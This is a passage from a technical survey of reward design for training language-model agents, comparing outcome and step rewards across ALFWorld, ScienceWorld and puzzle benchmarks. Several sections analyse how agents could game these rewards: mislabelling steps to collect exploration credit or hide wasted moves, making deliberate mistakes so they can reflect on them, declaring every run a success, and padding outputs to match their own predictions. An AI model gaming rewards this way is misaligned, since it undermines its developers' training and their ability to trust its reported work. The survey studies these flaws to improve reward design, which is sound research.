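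Recovery makes success common enough to learn from, but it also makes flawed successes possible. In the sixty-turn example, a run with ten wasted steps gets the same reward as a perfect run. Training still favours reliability on average, because agents that waste fewer turns run out of them less often. Once the agent nearly always finishes in time, though, the outcome reward does very little to discourage waste.

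### When outcome labels are nearly enough

The best-known theoretical argument against the need for step labels is in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025). The paper considers a fixed set of runs that an earlier policy (a rule for choosing actions) collected. Each step has a hidden reward that depends only on the situation and the action, and the label on a run is the sum of its step rewards. The learner searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose sums best match the labels, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards, and passes the completed data to any algorithm that expects step rewards.

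With n runs of T steps each, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most of the order of

T^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of candidates, one of which must be correct, and 1 − δ is the probability that the bound holds. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the policy visits any combination of situation and action more often than the data do. Algorithms that see real step rewards also depend on C, so the outcome labels cost only a power of T and not an exponential.

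This is surprising, because the learner might overrate one step, underrate the next and still match every label. Jia and colleagues show that such errors are limited when different runs pass through the same situations. Suppose a run can reach a midpoint by route A or B and leave it by C or D, and the totals are 2 for AC, 1 for AD, 1 for BC and 0 for BD. From these four labels, the learner can work out that A is worth one more than B, and C one more than D. It can't work out how much of a total belongs to the first half, but it doesn't need to know this if it only has to choose between routes.

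The argument depends on different runs reaching the same situation. When a language model's situation is its entire transcript, two runs that differ in one early word never share a situation again. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of whole runs, which can be exponentially worse. If the data come from a policy that picks between two actions at random, and the best policy always takes the first, the ratio of the best policy's probability to the data policy's is 2 for a single step but over a million for a run of twenty. In ALFWorld, one could instead describe the situation by the simulator's list of facts, which would let different runs reach the same situation again. The theorem would then apply only if that list captured everything relevant to later rewards.

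Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more precisely how many extra runs outcome labels require. When the outcome is a sum of step rewards, learning from outcome labels takes on the order of T⁴ runs, compared with a known minimum on the order of T³ for step labels, so the increase is at most a factor of T. Their hardest case is a simple chain with two actions per step, where actions have no random effects, so the added difficulty comes purely from combining T rewards into one number.

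They also replaced the sum with a product, so that a run scores 1 only if every step succeeds, as Yuan and colleagues assumed. The number of attempts needed then grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a lock with twenty two-way switches, each with one right setting, Ren and Xie's bound implies that any learner given random attempts may need more than 260,000 of them to come reasonably close to the best policy if it sees only whether the lock opened. If each switch were labelled right or wrong, one attempt would reveal the whole combination.

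The lock's result can be made a sum again by recording in the situation whether any switch so far is wrong, and giving a reward of 1 for the last switch if every switch is right. The difficulty then moves to C, which becomes very large because random attempts almost never reach the last switch without a mistake. A good base model reduces this problem. If it gets each of fifty steps right with probability 0.9, the corresponding ratio is 194, which is also the average number of runs it needs per success.

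The comparison has two further limits for agents. In these theorems, a step's value is its contribution to the result, so an invalid inference that never affects the result has the same value as a valid one. The near-equivalence therefore applies to learning to succeed, not to learning to reason soundly. The theorems also concern the information in the data, which a given training method may fail to use. Jia and colleagues suggest that any advantage of process supervision in practice probably comes from limitations of the algorithms. GRPO with an outcome reward is a good candidate for an algorithm with this kind of limitation, because it does not infer step values.

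### Learning while exploring

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis from fixed data sets to agents that collect their own data during reinforcement learning. Its algorithm keeps a set of plausible estimates of step rewards and future values, acts on the most optimistic one, and revises the set after each outcome. It needs about T times as many runs as a comparable algorithm with step rewards, provided that a single data distribution could cover all the policies under consideration reasonably well.

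The two-stage method that works on fixed data can fail when the learner has to explore. If it first fits step rewards to the outcomes and then decides where to explore, a wrong fit may keep it away from the runs that would correct the error, and in the worst case it never learns. The algorithm therefore has to estimate rewards and future values together. It also has to solve an optimisation problem that is impractical for large models, except in a simpler version for environments without randomness.

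Chen, Jia and colleagues found an exception in which an outcome reward is not enough, even though each run has only two steps. The learner knows in advance how actions change the situation, and the rewards follow a simple formula with d unknown numbers. The number of runs it needs grows roughly as d² with step rewards but exponentially in d with outcome rewards. The two separate rewards are easy to learn from, but learning from their total is like a known hard problem in which almost every choice returns the same uninformative reward.

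### Added rewards that leave the best policy alone

A process reward can also change which behaviour is best. Suppose a kitchen agent has found its knife and needs five more turns to finish its task, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. It has twenty turns left, and the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for each of the twenty places it has not visited. Finishing right away earns 1, but visiting fifteen new places first, one per turn, earns 2.5 in total, so the best policy is to delay finishing. If the bonus exceeds 0.2, the best policy is to visit all twenty places and never finish, because the last five visits earn more than the task.

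Ng, Harada and Russell found a class of added rewards that avoids this in 1999. Assign to each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for a move from s to s′ add the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which rewards count for less with each step of delay. Any policy that is best with this addition is also best without it, and the reverse holds too. The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1. The additions along a run then cancel in pairs, leaving only the final potential minus the initial one, so the route between them makes no difference.

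Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on that work, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the theorem with a cyclist. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal makes a move forward worth +2 and leaves a move back at −1, so the cyclist gains 1 by going forward and back and can do so forever. If the bonus instead comes from potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road, a move back also loses 3 and is worth −4. Going forward and back then totals −2, the same as without a bonus.

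Runs that stop after a limited number of steps need one more condition, because an agent could otherwise gain reward by stopping where the potential is high. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedy of setting the potential to zero at the end of every run. In the kitchen, the potential could be 0.1 times the number of new places visited. The agent still receives 0.1 for each new place, but it loses the total when the run ends, so wandering adds no reward overall. Forbes and colleagues also proved that potentials may depend on the whole history of a run under a slightly more general condition, and gave a method for converting most exploration bonuses to this form.

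Because of the same cancellation, adding a potential-based reward doesn't change the advantages in GRPO if each run is scored by its total reward, since every total in the group shifts by the same amount. Such rewards can help only a method that credits steps separately. The step-by-step version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* does this, but its normalisation makes the total depend on the number of steps, which breaks the exact guarantee.

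A reward of 1 for every approved step is not potential-based either, and an agent could collect more reward by taking more approved steps than it needs. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by basing each turn's advantage only on that turn's own reward, so a step gets no credit for prolonging the run.

A particularly useful potential is the chance of success from the current situation under some reference policy. The reward for each step is then the change it makes to that chance. Jia and colleagues prove that these rewards have the same best policy as the original task, whatever the reference policy. They also prove that using the chance itself as the reward for each step, as some methods do, can produce a policy that falls short of the best one by a third of the maximum reward.

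Suppose the reference policy in the cup game lifts cups until it knows where the red cylinder is, so its chance of success is always 1. If the reward is the change in that chance, a guess with two cups left lowers the chance to a half and earns −0.5, while another lift leaves it at 1 and earns 0. Needless lifts after the agent has found the cylinder also earn 0, but they would earn 1 each if the reward were the chance itself. In practice, developers often estimate these chances by restarting the game from the same point. If the cylinder stays under cup 4 in every restart, a guess still earns −0.5 on average, but a wrong guess earns −1 and a correct one earns 0, the same as a careful lift.

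### Equally good in training

All of these results concern how fast an agent learns or which policy is best in its training environment, not what the agent will do on unseen tasks. Suppose that in every training kitchen the knife lies on a countertop. One agent checks the countertops and would give up if they were empty, while another would go on to open the drawers. Both always succeed in training, and both are optimal there. By Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem, adding a potential-based reward keeps them both optimal, but training may produce either one. A step checker that looks only at actions can't tell them apart, because their actions in training are identical. A checker could do so only if the second agent wrote down its plan to open the drawers and the checker rewarded that plan.

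## Training experiments that reward labelled planning, exploration and reflection

RLVMR (Zhang et al., July 2025) has agents write down this kind of plan. The agent labels each step with the kind of thinking behind it, and a program uses the label to choose which rule to apply. The rules can detect only what appears in the record of the run, the simulator's responses and the final result.

### How labelled steps earn rewards

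Training has two stages. An ordinary language model doesn't usually label its steps, so it first learns the format by imitating about 200 annotated runs, far fewer than ALFWorld's 3,553 training tasks. Reinforcement learning then rewards both the final result and labelled steps.

There are four labels. "Planning" marks a step in which the agent works out how to do the task, and "explore" marks a search for objects or information. "Reflection" is for working out what went wrong, and "monitor" is for following the current plan and keeping track of progress. The main rules are simple:

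- A planning step earns a reward if the run eventually succeeds.
- An exploration step earns one if it leads somewhere new.
- A reflection step earns one if the agent then corrects a failing course.
- Output that breaks the label format incurs a penalty.

RLVMR gives each step an advantage with two parts, which can be written as

A = α · A_run + (1 − α) · A_label

A_run measures the run's final result relative to those of other runs at the same task, as in GRPO. A_label depends on the individual step's score. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them.

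Suppose four agents look for a knife, each run has one planning step and two exploration steps, and α is one half. Runs 1 and 2 succeed, and the other two run out of turns. Run 1 has a sensible plan. Run 2 has a poor one, to look in the fridge, but the agent ignores it and finds the knife on a countertop. Runs 1 and 2 each include one visit to a new place and one return visit. Run 3 has a sensible plan, and the agent visits two new places without finding a knife. In run 4, the agent goes back twice to a cabinet it has already seen.

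The final results are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so A_run is +1 for the first two runs and −1 for the others. To calculate A_label, we compare each step's score with the scores of all steps in the group with the same label. Four of the eight exploration steps reached a new place, so A_label is +1 for those four and −1 for the other four.

| Step | A_run | A_label | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible plan, run 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
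| Poor plan, run 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sensible plan, run 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| New place, runs 1 and 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Return visit, runs 1 and 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| New place, run 3 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Return visit, run 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With an outcome reward alone, every step would receive the number in the A_run column. The exploration rule removes the credit for return visits in successful runs and the blame for a reasonable search in a failed run. The planning rule changes nothing here, because a plan's score is the result of its run.

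The exploration rule has more influence on hard tasks. If one run in eight succeeds, each failed run has an A_run of about −0.38. Visiting a new place in a failed run, with an A_label of +1, still gets a combined advantage of about +0.31, so training encourages the agent to keep exploring new places before it has learned to finish the task. When all the runs succeed, A_run is zero, but new places and return visits still get different scores, so the agent can keep learning to waste fewer turns.

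### A lucky success rewards a poor plan

The poor plan in run 2 received the same reward as the good one in run 1, although the agent did not follow it. The sensible plan in run 3 was penalised because the agent ran out of time. Over many runs, good plans should succeed more often than bad ones, so training should favour them on average. But an outcome reward already has that effect. Scoring plans by the final result increases their share of the credit without adding any information about their quality.

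More data of the same kind may not be enough to tell whether planning helps. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods, Zhang (2026) proves that a record of text, actions and results may not show whether an action helped or hurt. In a kitchen version of the proof, half of the kitchens differ from the rest in a way the text does not mention. The agent writes a plan in exactly those kitchens, and every run succeeds. The same records would result whether planning raises the average success rate by 50 percentage points or lowers it by 50. Planning raises the rate if the agent would have failed in those kitchens without a plan, and a plan would have made no difference elsewhere. It lowers the rate if the agent would have succeeded in those kitchens anyway, and a plan would have ruined its runs in the others.

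The survey's remedy is to compare different actions from the same restored state, following the same procedure after each action. In ALFWorld, this could mean resetting the simulator to just before the plan and continuing several times with the agent's plan and several times with an alternative. Feeding the earlier text back to the model is not enough if the environment has changed in ways the text does not record. Restored comparisons would test plans much better than RLVMR's rule does, but each would require additional runs.

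If the knife was always on a countertop in training, even a restored comparison would give no extra credit to the plan to open drawers. RLVMR would reward that plan after a success, but it would also reward a plan to give up after searching the last countertop.

### New places that are of no use

The exploration rule does distinguish between steps in the same run, but by whether they are new. An agent that needs a knife gets the same reward for visiting a new bathroom shelf as for visiting a new kitchen drawer. Once it has the knife, it can still earn rewards by labelling further visits "explore". A checker could reduce this problem by rewarding exploration only until the agent had found every object the task required. It would need access to the simulator's hidden list of facts, which is possible in ALFWorld but not on an ordinary website.

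Return visits can also be necessary, as when the agent finds the knife and has to go back to the sink it saw earlier. It could avoid a low exploration score by labelling that step "monitor", which is probably the right label. But because the agent chooses the label, and the label affects how the step is scored, it could also use "monitor" to conceal an aimless return to an empty cabinet. If all monitoring steps had the same score, their A_label would be zero. In the example above, relabelling a wasteful return visit in a successful run would then raise its combined advantage from 0 to +0.5.

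*DPEPO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses novelty differently. Its agent works in four copies of the same environment at once and chooses which copies to act in at each turn. A step scores up to 2, and the score falls when the agent repeats an action, or repeats an action from the same state, within one copy or across copies. The method then multiplies the run's advantage by the step score if the run did better than average, and by 2 minus the step score otherwise.

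If a successful run has an advantage of +1 and a failed run has −1, a completely new step gets +2 in the successful run and 0 in the failed run. A repetitive step with a score of 0.5 gets +0.5 and −1.5. Novelty can therefore increase the credit for a success or remove the blame for a failure, but it can never give a failed run's steps positive credit. Adding the two parts, as RLVMR does, can give those steps positive credit on hard tasks, as the +0.31 above showed. Multiplying them also has a drawback, since it provides no signal when every run succeeds or every run fails.

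With a 7-billion-parameter model, the DPEPO agent succeeded on 98.6% of seen ALFWorld tasks and 97.8% of unseen ones. A run counts as a success if any of the copies reaches the goal, so these results don't isolate the effect of the novelty rewards. If four independent attempts each had a 60% chance of success, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. The copies in DPEPO are not independent, and the agent can share information between them, but it clearly has more opportunities than an agent in a single kitchen.

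The reflection rule carries a different risk, that an agent might make mistakes in order to correct them. For example, it could try to clean a knife at a countertop, read "Nothing happens", reflect, and go to the sink. The two-part advantage gives some protection because it assigns the reflection's score to the reflection and not to the mistake before it. The rule also cannot reward an agent that silently checks where it is before acting and goes straight to the sink, because that agent has no mistake to reflect on.

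### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested RLVMR on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld at three levels of novelty. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same levels and describes them in detail. In ALFWorld, level 0 has the same kinds of objects and containers as training, in new positions or quantities. Level 1 has the same six types of task, but with unfamiliar objects and instructions, such as putting a watch in a safe when neither appeared in training. For level 2, the agent trains on only four types of task and is tested on the other two, so the level 2 score comes from a separately trained agent. ScienceWorld has three similar levels.

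With a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, RLVMR succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks at level 0 and 91.8% at level 1. At level 2, it reached 83.6%. The comparison in *DPEPO* includes these scores for models of that size:

| Method, 7B model | ALFWorld level 0 | ALFWorld level 1 | ScienceWorld level 0 | ScienceWorld level 1 | ScienceWorld level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 70.3% | 74.2% | 62.5% | 40.6% | 28.1% |
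| GRPO, outcome reward | 77.6% | 77.3% | 49.1% | 30.1% | 26.6% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 90.2% | 53.4% | 25.2% | 25.8% |
| RLVMR | 91.4% | 91.8% | 67.2% | 43.0% | 32.2% |

ETO first trains an agent to imitate expert runs, then trains it to prefer successful runs to its own failures. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, finds states that several runs have in common and compares what followed from the different actions taken there. It needs neither labels nor a step checker.

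RLVMR has the best score in every column. Its lead over GRPO is large at levels 0 and 1 in both environments, but only 5.6 points at level 2 of ScienceWorld, where RLVMR still fails two thirds of the time. On ALFWorld, GiGPO scores within two points of RLVMR.

Cheng and colleagues also compare the methods on ALFWorld level 2 with a smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters: GRPO with an outcome reward scores 29.7%, GiGPO 48.0% and RLVMR 56.3%. All three are far below their level 1 scores of 71.1%, 83.2% and 87.9%. RLVMR loses about 32 points between those levels with the small model, but only about 8 with the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model may have started with more knowledge of household tasks, so part of its 83.6% may not come from this training.

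These comparisons are less independent than the number of papers suggests. Cheng and colleagues took their RLVMR and GiGPO scores from the original RLVMR paper instead of rerunning either method. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) also lists the 83.6% beside other published results, but warns that base models, training budgets and test splits differ. According to *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), methods that train for long enough approach ALFWorld's ceiling and differ mainly in how fast they reach it, so a lead at a fixed point in training may partly reflect faster learning.

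Zhang and colleagues attribute their gains to better reasoning, including far fewer redundant actions and better recovery from errors. Outcome-trained agents do take redundant actions in some runs. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) follows six ALFWorld games step by step. A GRPO agent spent about a third of its steps on actions with no effect, while a GiGPO agent kept moving among the same three to seven places. Both failed all six games. The paper's own agent, trained with another kind of step reward, solved them all, and 30 of its 38 moves between places led somewhere new. But the paper selected games that only this agent had solved, so these figures cannot be taken as typical rates.

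A fall in repeated actions is also weaker evidence of better reasoning than the success rate at level 2. RLVMR rewards exploration for reaching new places, so fewer repeats show that the agent learned this rule, as one would expect if training worked at all. The rule does not directly reward finishing the unfamiliar type of task tested at level 2.

### Labels, annotated runs and rewards

RLVMR differs from GRPO with an outcome reward in several ways, any of which could account for the gain. It begins with annotated runs, makes the agent label its thinking, rewards some labelled steps, and assigns different advantages to steps within a run.

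Giving steps different advantages probably matters a great deal on ALFWorld. GiGPO does this too, and it achieves most of the improvement without labelling the reasoning. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model at level 2, it gains 18.3 points over GRPO, compared with 26.6 for RLVMR. This fits the theoretical result that outcome labels are much more useful when different runs pass through the same situations, as they often do in a small kitchen. On ScienceWorld, however, GiGPO does worse than GRPO at level 2 with both model sizes, so finer credit for the final result does not explain RLVMR's lead there.

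Good example runs may be more important in ScienceWorld. With the 7-billion-parameter model, ETO, which learns from expert runs, beats GRPO at all three levels and scores only 2.4 to 4.7 points below RLVMR. A small agent that starts without examples may almost never complete a long laboratory procedure, leaving GRPO little to learn from. ETO's results are only indirect evidence about RLVMR, because ETO uses its examples differently and also learns from failed attempts.

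Cheng and colleagues tested the rewards more closely. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model from its base version, without first showing it annotated runs. The agent labelled its actions, and a program scored each step by matching the text of the action against its label. One reward used only success, and another averaged four numbers: success and the mean step scores in the first, middle and last thirds of the run. They ran each experiment with four random seeds.

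| Reward, 1.5B model | ALFWorld level 0 | ALFWorld level 1 | ALFWorld level 2 | ScienceWorld level 0 | ScienceWorld level 1 | ScienceWorld level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6% | 71.1% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 13.7% | 10.9% |
| Average with step scores | 88.1% | 85.4% | 30.5% | 37.9% | 31.3% | 18.0% |
| Reward found by search | 91.0% | 89.1% | 65.0% | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.1% |

Adding the step scores improved ALFWorld success on familiar types of task by 11.5 points at level 0 and 14.3 at level 1, almost matching RLVMR's published results. It made hardly any difference at level 2, which tests new types of task. The 95% confidence intervals for the first two rewards overlap almost completely at that level, at 26 to 33% and 26 to 35%.

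RLVMR's annotated runs do not necessarily explain its better transfer, because the simple-average method has weaknesses that could also explain the difference. The simple average is a poor reward because a failed run in which every step earns approval scores 0.75, while a success with no approved steps scores 0.25. The method also gives a single advantage to the whole run, so it cannot favour one step over another within a run, as RLVMR does. It also uses text matching instead of checking whether, for example, a reflection led to a correction.

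The third row of the table suggests that the weights matter more than the annotated runs. Cheng and colleagues trained a second, smaller language model to combine the same four numbers into better reward formulas. They trained an agent with each formula and measured its success on tasks set aside from the training set. They then used the best formula to train a new agent from the base model, without annotated runs. This agent reached 65.0% at ALFWorld level 2, above RLVMR's published 56.3%. However, the search took a lot of compute, with 16 rounds of eight formulas each for ALFWorld.

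One formula from the search is

success + (early score × middle score) / 2 − (late score) / 3

Any successful run gets at least 0.67 under this formula and no failed run gets more than 0.5, so step scores can never rank a failure above a success. The formula also rewards approved steps early in the run and penalises them late. This might encourage an agent to explore before getting on with the task, though results from other formulas make that doubtful. One formula subtracts five times the late score, so a success can rank far below a failure, yet the agent trained with it completed 89.8% of the validation tasks. An agent trained with another formula, which gives the step scores almost no weight, completed 86.5%. Three agents all trained with the same formula ranged from 87.5% to 89.3%.

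All of these validation tasks were of the four familiar types, where success seems to depend little on exactly what the step scores reward. The choice of reward had much more effect on the two unfamiliar types, but with only two, the size of that effect could depend on which types were held out.

The formula with almost no weight on step scores, which multiplies the early score by 0.0001, also differs more from an outcome reward than it appears to. Suppose all eight runs in a group succeed, four with an early score of 1 and four with 0.5. Their rewards differ by only 0.00005, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.000025, so the advantages are again +1 and −1, lowered a little by the small constant that keeps the division stable. When some runs fail, the step scores hardly matter. The formula ranks runs by success first and uses the step scores to break ties. This would be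 a sensible way to reward labelled thinking, since it never gives a failed run credit for looking well organised.

Cheng and colleagues also ran a mathematics experiment in which a program rewarded signs of orderly work without checking the reasoning. They averaged the reward for a correct answer with three others: for putting the answer in a box, for writing markers such as "Step 1", and for mentioning the correct answer anywhere. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way on MATH, a set of competition problems, scored 54.9% on that benchmark, compared with 59.1% when only the answer counted. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, it scored slightly higher with the extra rewards, at 83.6% compared with 82.9%. These checks are much cruder than RLVMR's rules, but the step markers, like RLVMR's labels, are easy to write whether or not they reflect the reasoning.

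### Rewarding correct verdicts on one's own answers

A program can check a model's judgement of its own answer more easily than it can check a plan. *Trust, but Verify* observes that models often reflect superficially and fail to verify their work properly. It introduces RISE, a method that trains a model to solve problems and verify its own solutions at the same time. The program that checks the answer can also check the model's verdict on it, so both tasks have verifiable rewards. Unlike a reflection label in RLVMR, a verdict can be scored even if the model does not act on it.

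A model can have a high rate of correct verdicts without being able to spot errors. If it solves 80% of its problems, it can call every solution correct and be right 80% of the time. Comparing several verdicts on the same solution helps. If seven out of eight accept an incorrect solution, GRPO gives the one correct verdict a large advantage because it is rare, even if approving every solution would be right most of the time.

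The reward is less suitable for detecting flawed successes. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions, of which 60 have the correct answer, but 15 of those 60 contain an invalid step. A verifier that accepts only correct answers reached by sound reasoning would accept 45 solutions and reject 55. If the program checks only the final answers, it would mark 15 of those rejections as mistakes, and it would give a perfect score to a verifier that ignored the reasoning but always recognised whether an answer was correct. RISE-style rewards can therefore teach a model to recognise wrong answers, but they also train it to accept correct answers reached through invalid steps.

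*RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents in ALFWorld, WebShop and two puzzle games. After each run, the agent writes a reflection that includes a verdict on whether it succeeded. In one version of the method, the agent receives a reward equal to the run's own outcome reward if the verdict is correct, and zero otherwise. If failed runs have an outcome reward of zero, the agent gets nothing for correctly recognising a failure, so it could maximise this reward by declaring every run a success. A fixed reward for each correct verdict would avoid this.

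The reflection in RetroAgent also includes an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how much of the task the agent completed. If the estimate is higher than the best average success rate so far on that task, the agent earns the difference as a further reward. For example, an agent that has never succeeded at buying a certain product might find it, fail to complete the purchase, and estimate its progress at 0.6. It then earns a further 0.6 for that run. The agent can therefore learn from partial progress before its first success, but the reward is not verifiable, because a language model produces the estimate. The agent can also earn the reward repeatedly for the same partial progress, since the threshold rises only when the success rate does. GRPO reduces this problem somewhat, because equal rewards throughout a group cancel out.

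RetroAgent beat GRPO by 18.3 points on ALFWorld and 15.4 on WebShop. It also keeps written lessons from earlier runs and gives them to the agent on similar tasks, so these gains cannot be credited to the verdict reward alone.

### Rewarding accurate predictions about one's own attempts

Kim, Jang and Yang (2025), in *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*, train a model to predict features of its own solutions. While it answers a question, the model separately predicts how often it will succeed, which concepts its solution will use and how long the solution will be. It earns a reward for accurate predictions in addition to the usual one for a correct answer. Kim and colleagues report that learning to make these predictions can improve the model.

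The true values are easy to obtain because GRPO already makes a group of attempts at each question. A program can count the successes, measure the lengths and search the text for the predicted concepts without judging whether the reasoning was valid. A successful guess therefore counts towards the success rate as much as a proof does, and a concept counts as used even if the solution only mentions it.

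Small groups of attempts make the success rate a noisy target. If the model has a 50% chance on a question and predicts 50%, the observed rate in eight attempts will differ by about 14 percentage points on average. On a question it always gets right, a prediction of 100% will match the observed rate exactly. A reward for closeness would therefore tend to be higher on very easy or impossible questions, even if the model estimated its chances equally well on all questions. This is less of a problem when training compares several predictions about the same question, since they are all scored against the same observed rate.

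A model could also make its predictions come true by changing its behaviour. It might pad a short solution to the predicted length, or use a predicted concept where a simpler method would do. Making the prediction separately from the answer, as Kim and colleagues do, reduces this risk. The problem would be harder to avoid with an agent that predicts and acts in the same run, because its actions affect how predictable the next observation is. For example, an agent that stays in one room can usually predict what it will observe next. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* reports that frequent rewards for prediction caused agents trained with GRPO to collapse.

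In Nelson and Narens's terms, rewards for verdicts and predictions train monitoring, while RLVMR's rewards for exploration and reflection also train control. The agents that answered too early in the cup game lacked control. Rewarding them for predicting that a guess had a 50% chance of succeeding could improve their calibration without making them any less ready to guess. Changing that behaviour requires a reward that depends on what the agent does when it is unsure.

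## Training experiments that check each step with an exact solver

A solver can provide such a reward if it can determine the best action from what the agent has seen so far. Puzzles and small games suit this approach because their rules are complete and good solvers already exist. Yuan and colleagues use these solvers in a training method called Verifiable Process Rewards (VPR). The solver checks each move the agent makes, but not the reasoning behind it.

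### Marking each move

The first version of the VPR paper, from May 2026, covers Tic-Tac-Toe, Sudoku and Minesweeper. For Tic-Tac-Toe, the checker is a tree search that simulates 10,000 continuations to find the strongest move, which it should rarely miss in such a small game. Each Sudoku puzzle has exactly one solution, so the checker can compare every digit the agent writes with the correct one.

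Minesweeper hides information, so its checker needs probabilities. The agent reveals cells on a 5 × 5 grid with five mines, and each safe cell shows how many of its neighbours contain a mine. There are 53,130 ways to place five mines on such a grid. The checker considers the layouts that fit every number revealed so far and computes, for each hidden cell,

P(mine) = (fitting layouts with a mine in that cell) / (all fitting layouts)

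Suppose one number means that exactly one of cells A and B has a mine, and another means that exactly one of A, B and C has a mine. The mine must be in A or B, so C is safe and the checker approves revealing it. If no other clue distinguishes A from B, each has a one-half probability of having the mine, so the checker does not approve revealing A, even if the mine is really in B. When no hidden cell is certain to be safe and no mine is certain enough to flag, the checker approves revealing the cell least likely to have a mine, even if it does have one.

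A lucky move can therefore earn extra reward in Sudoku but not in Minesweeper. The Sudoku checker evaluates only the digit, so a flawed success can occur within a single step. An agent that has narrowed a cell down to two digits and guesses the right one may get the same reward as an agent that deduced it.

A revised version of the paper replaces Tic-Tac-Toe with Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can get a box permanently stuck in a corner. The checker searches for the shortest solutions and approves every move that starts one. In all three games, an approved move earns 1 and an illegal or unreadable move earns −1, as does a wrong digit in Sudoku. Any other move earns 0, and there is no extra reward for winning.

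In this version the agent proposes four moves at each position. If they score 1, 1, 0 and −1, their mean is 0.25, so their advantages before rescaling are +0.75, +0.75, −0.25 and −1.25. The agent learns from all four but plays only one of the highest-scoring moves, which steers it towards positions it would seldom reach on its own. If each proposal has a 50% chance of being approved, at least one of the four will be approved 94% of the time. The agent then has a 52% chance of making ten approved moves in a row, compared with 0.1% if it proposes one move at a time.

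### Success on the training games

In the first version, the model trained with VPR solved 56.3% of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 48.4% for the model trained with an outcome reward. A model trained with sampled step values, estimated by playing on several times from the same position, solved 34.7%.

The revised version has much larger differences. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on each game and tested each trained model on five sets of 100 games:

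| Method | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver playing by itself | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |
| Base model | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
| VinePPO, sampled step values | 6.8% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| VPR | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |

VPR's lead over the outcome reward on Sudoku is 8 points in one version and 52 in the other, so its size evidently depends on the set-up. Sampled values do badly in both. VinePPO used three continuations from each position, and when the model has, say, a 2% chance of finishing from there, all three fail 94% of the time. Most positions then look equally hopeless. (The Minesweeper solver itself loses about a fifth of its games because it sometimes has to guess.)

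The comparison with GRPO tests the step rewards and the steering towards good positions together. On Sokoban, a plain form of VPR without the groups of four proposals reached 22.6%, so step rewards probably account for most of the gain. Yuan and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of training the model to imitate the solver's moves.

*CAST* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison. Its solver computes how many moves a position is from the solution, and each move is scored by how much it reduces that number. The best move scores 1, a wasted move 0 and a move in the wrong direction less than 0. A move that makes the puzzle unsolvable scores minus the whole remaining distance, so a Sokoban player who jams a box in a corner twelve moves from the end gets −12. To stop a few very bad moves from dominating training, a function compresses the scores, so that the −12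 becomes −3.2 and a good move scores 0.9. As with potential-based rewards, moving back and forth gains nothing.

The method rescales this score and adds a tenth of it to the ordinary outcome advantage. The trained agents succeeded on an average of 62.1% of new levels across Sokoban, Minesweeper and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, compared with 44.7% for the same method without the solver's scores (DAPO, a variant of GRPO). On levels harder than any in training, the averages were 28.4% with the solver's scores and 18.7% without them. These figures are means of three training runs, so the benefit of solver scores on the games themselves looks reliable.

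### Transfer to other tasks

The evidence that this training helps outside the games is weaker. In the first version of the VPR paper, ALFWorld success rose from 24.2% for the base model to at most 28.6% after training. Repeated evaluations had standard deviations of 2.4 points for the base model and 2.3 points for the highest-scoring trained model, so the gain is less than twice either standard deviation.

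For the revised version, Yuan and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a weaker model without instruction training, and trained it on mathematics and all three games together. They trained one comparison model on mathematics alone and another on mathematics and the games with an outcome reward.

| Training | Average of seven reasoning benchmarks | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | WebShop success |
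|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 1.3% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Mathematics | 49.3% | 11.6% | 21.8% | 0.5% |
| Mathematics and games, outcome reward | 51.3% | 11.0% | 32.8% | 0.6% |
| Mathematics and games, VPR | 52.8% | 16.1% | 42.0% | 1.3% |

Mathematics training produced most of the improvement on the reasoning benchmarks. VPR added a further 1.4 points over the outcome reward, almost entirely from two years of the AIME mathematics competition and from BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. VPR made little difference on three other benchmarks and did worse than the outcome reward on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. The largest gain, 4.8 points on AIME 2024, amounts to between one and two of the 30 questions.

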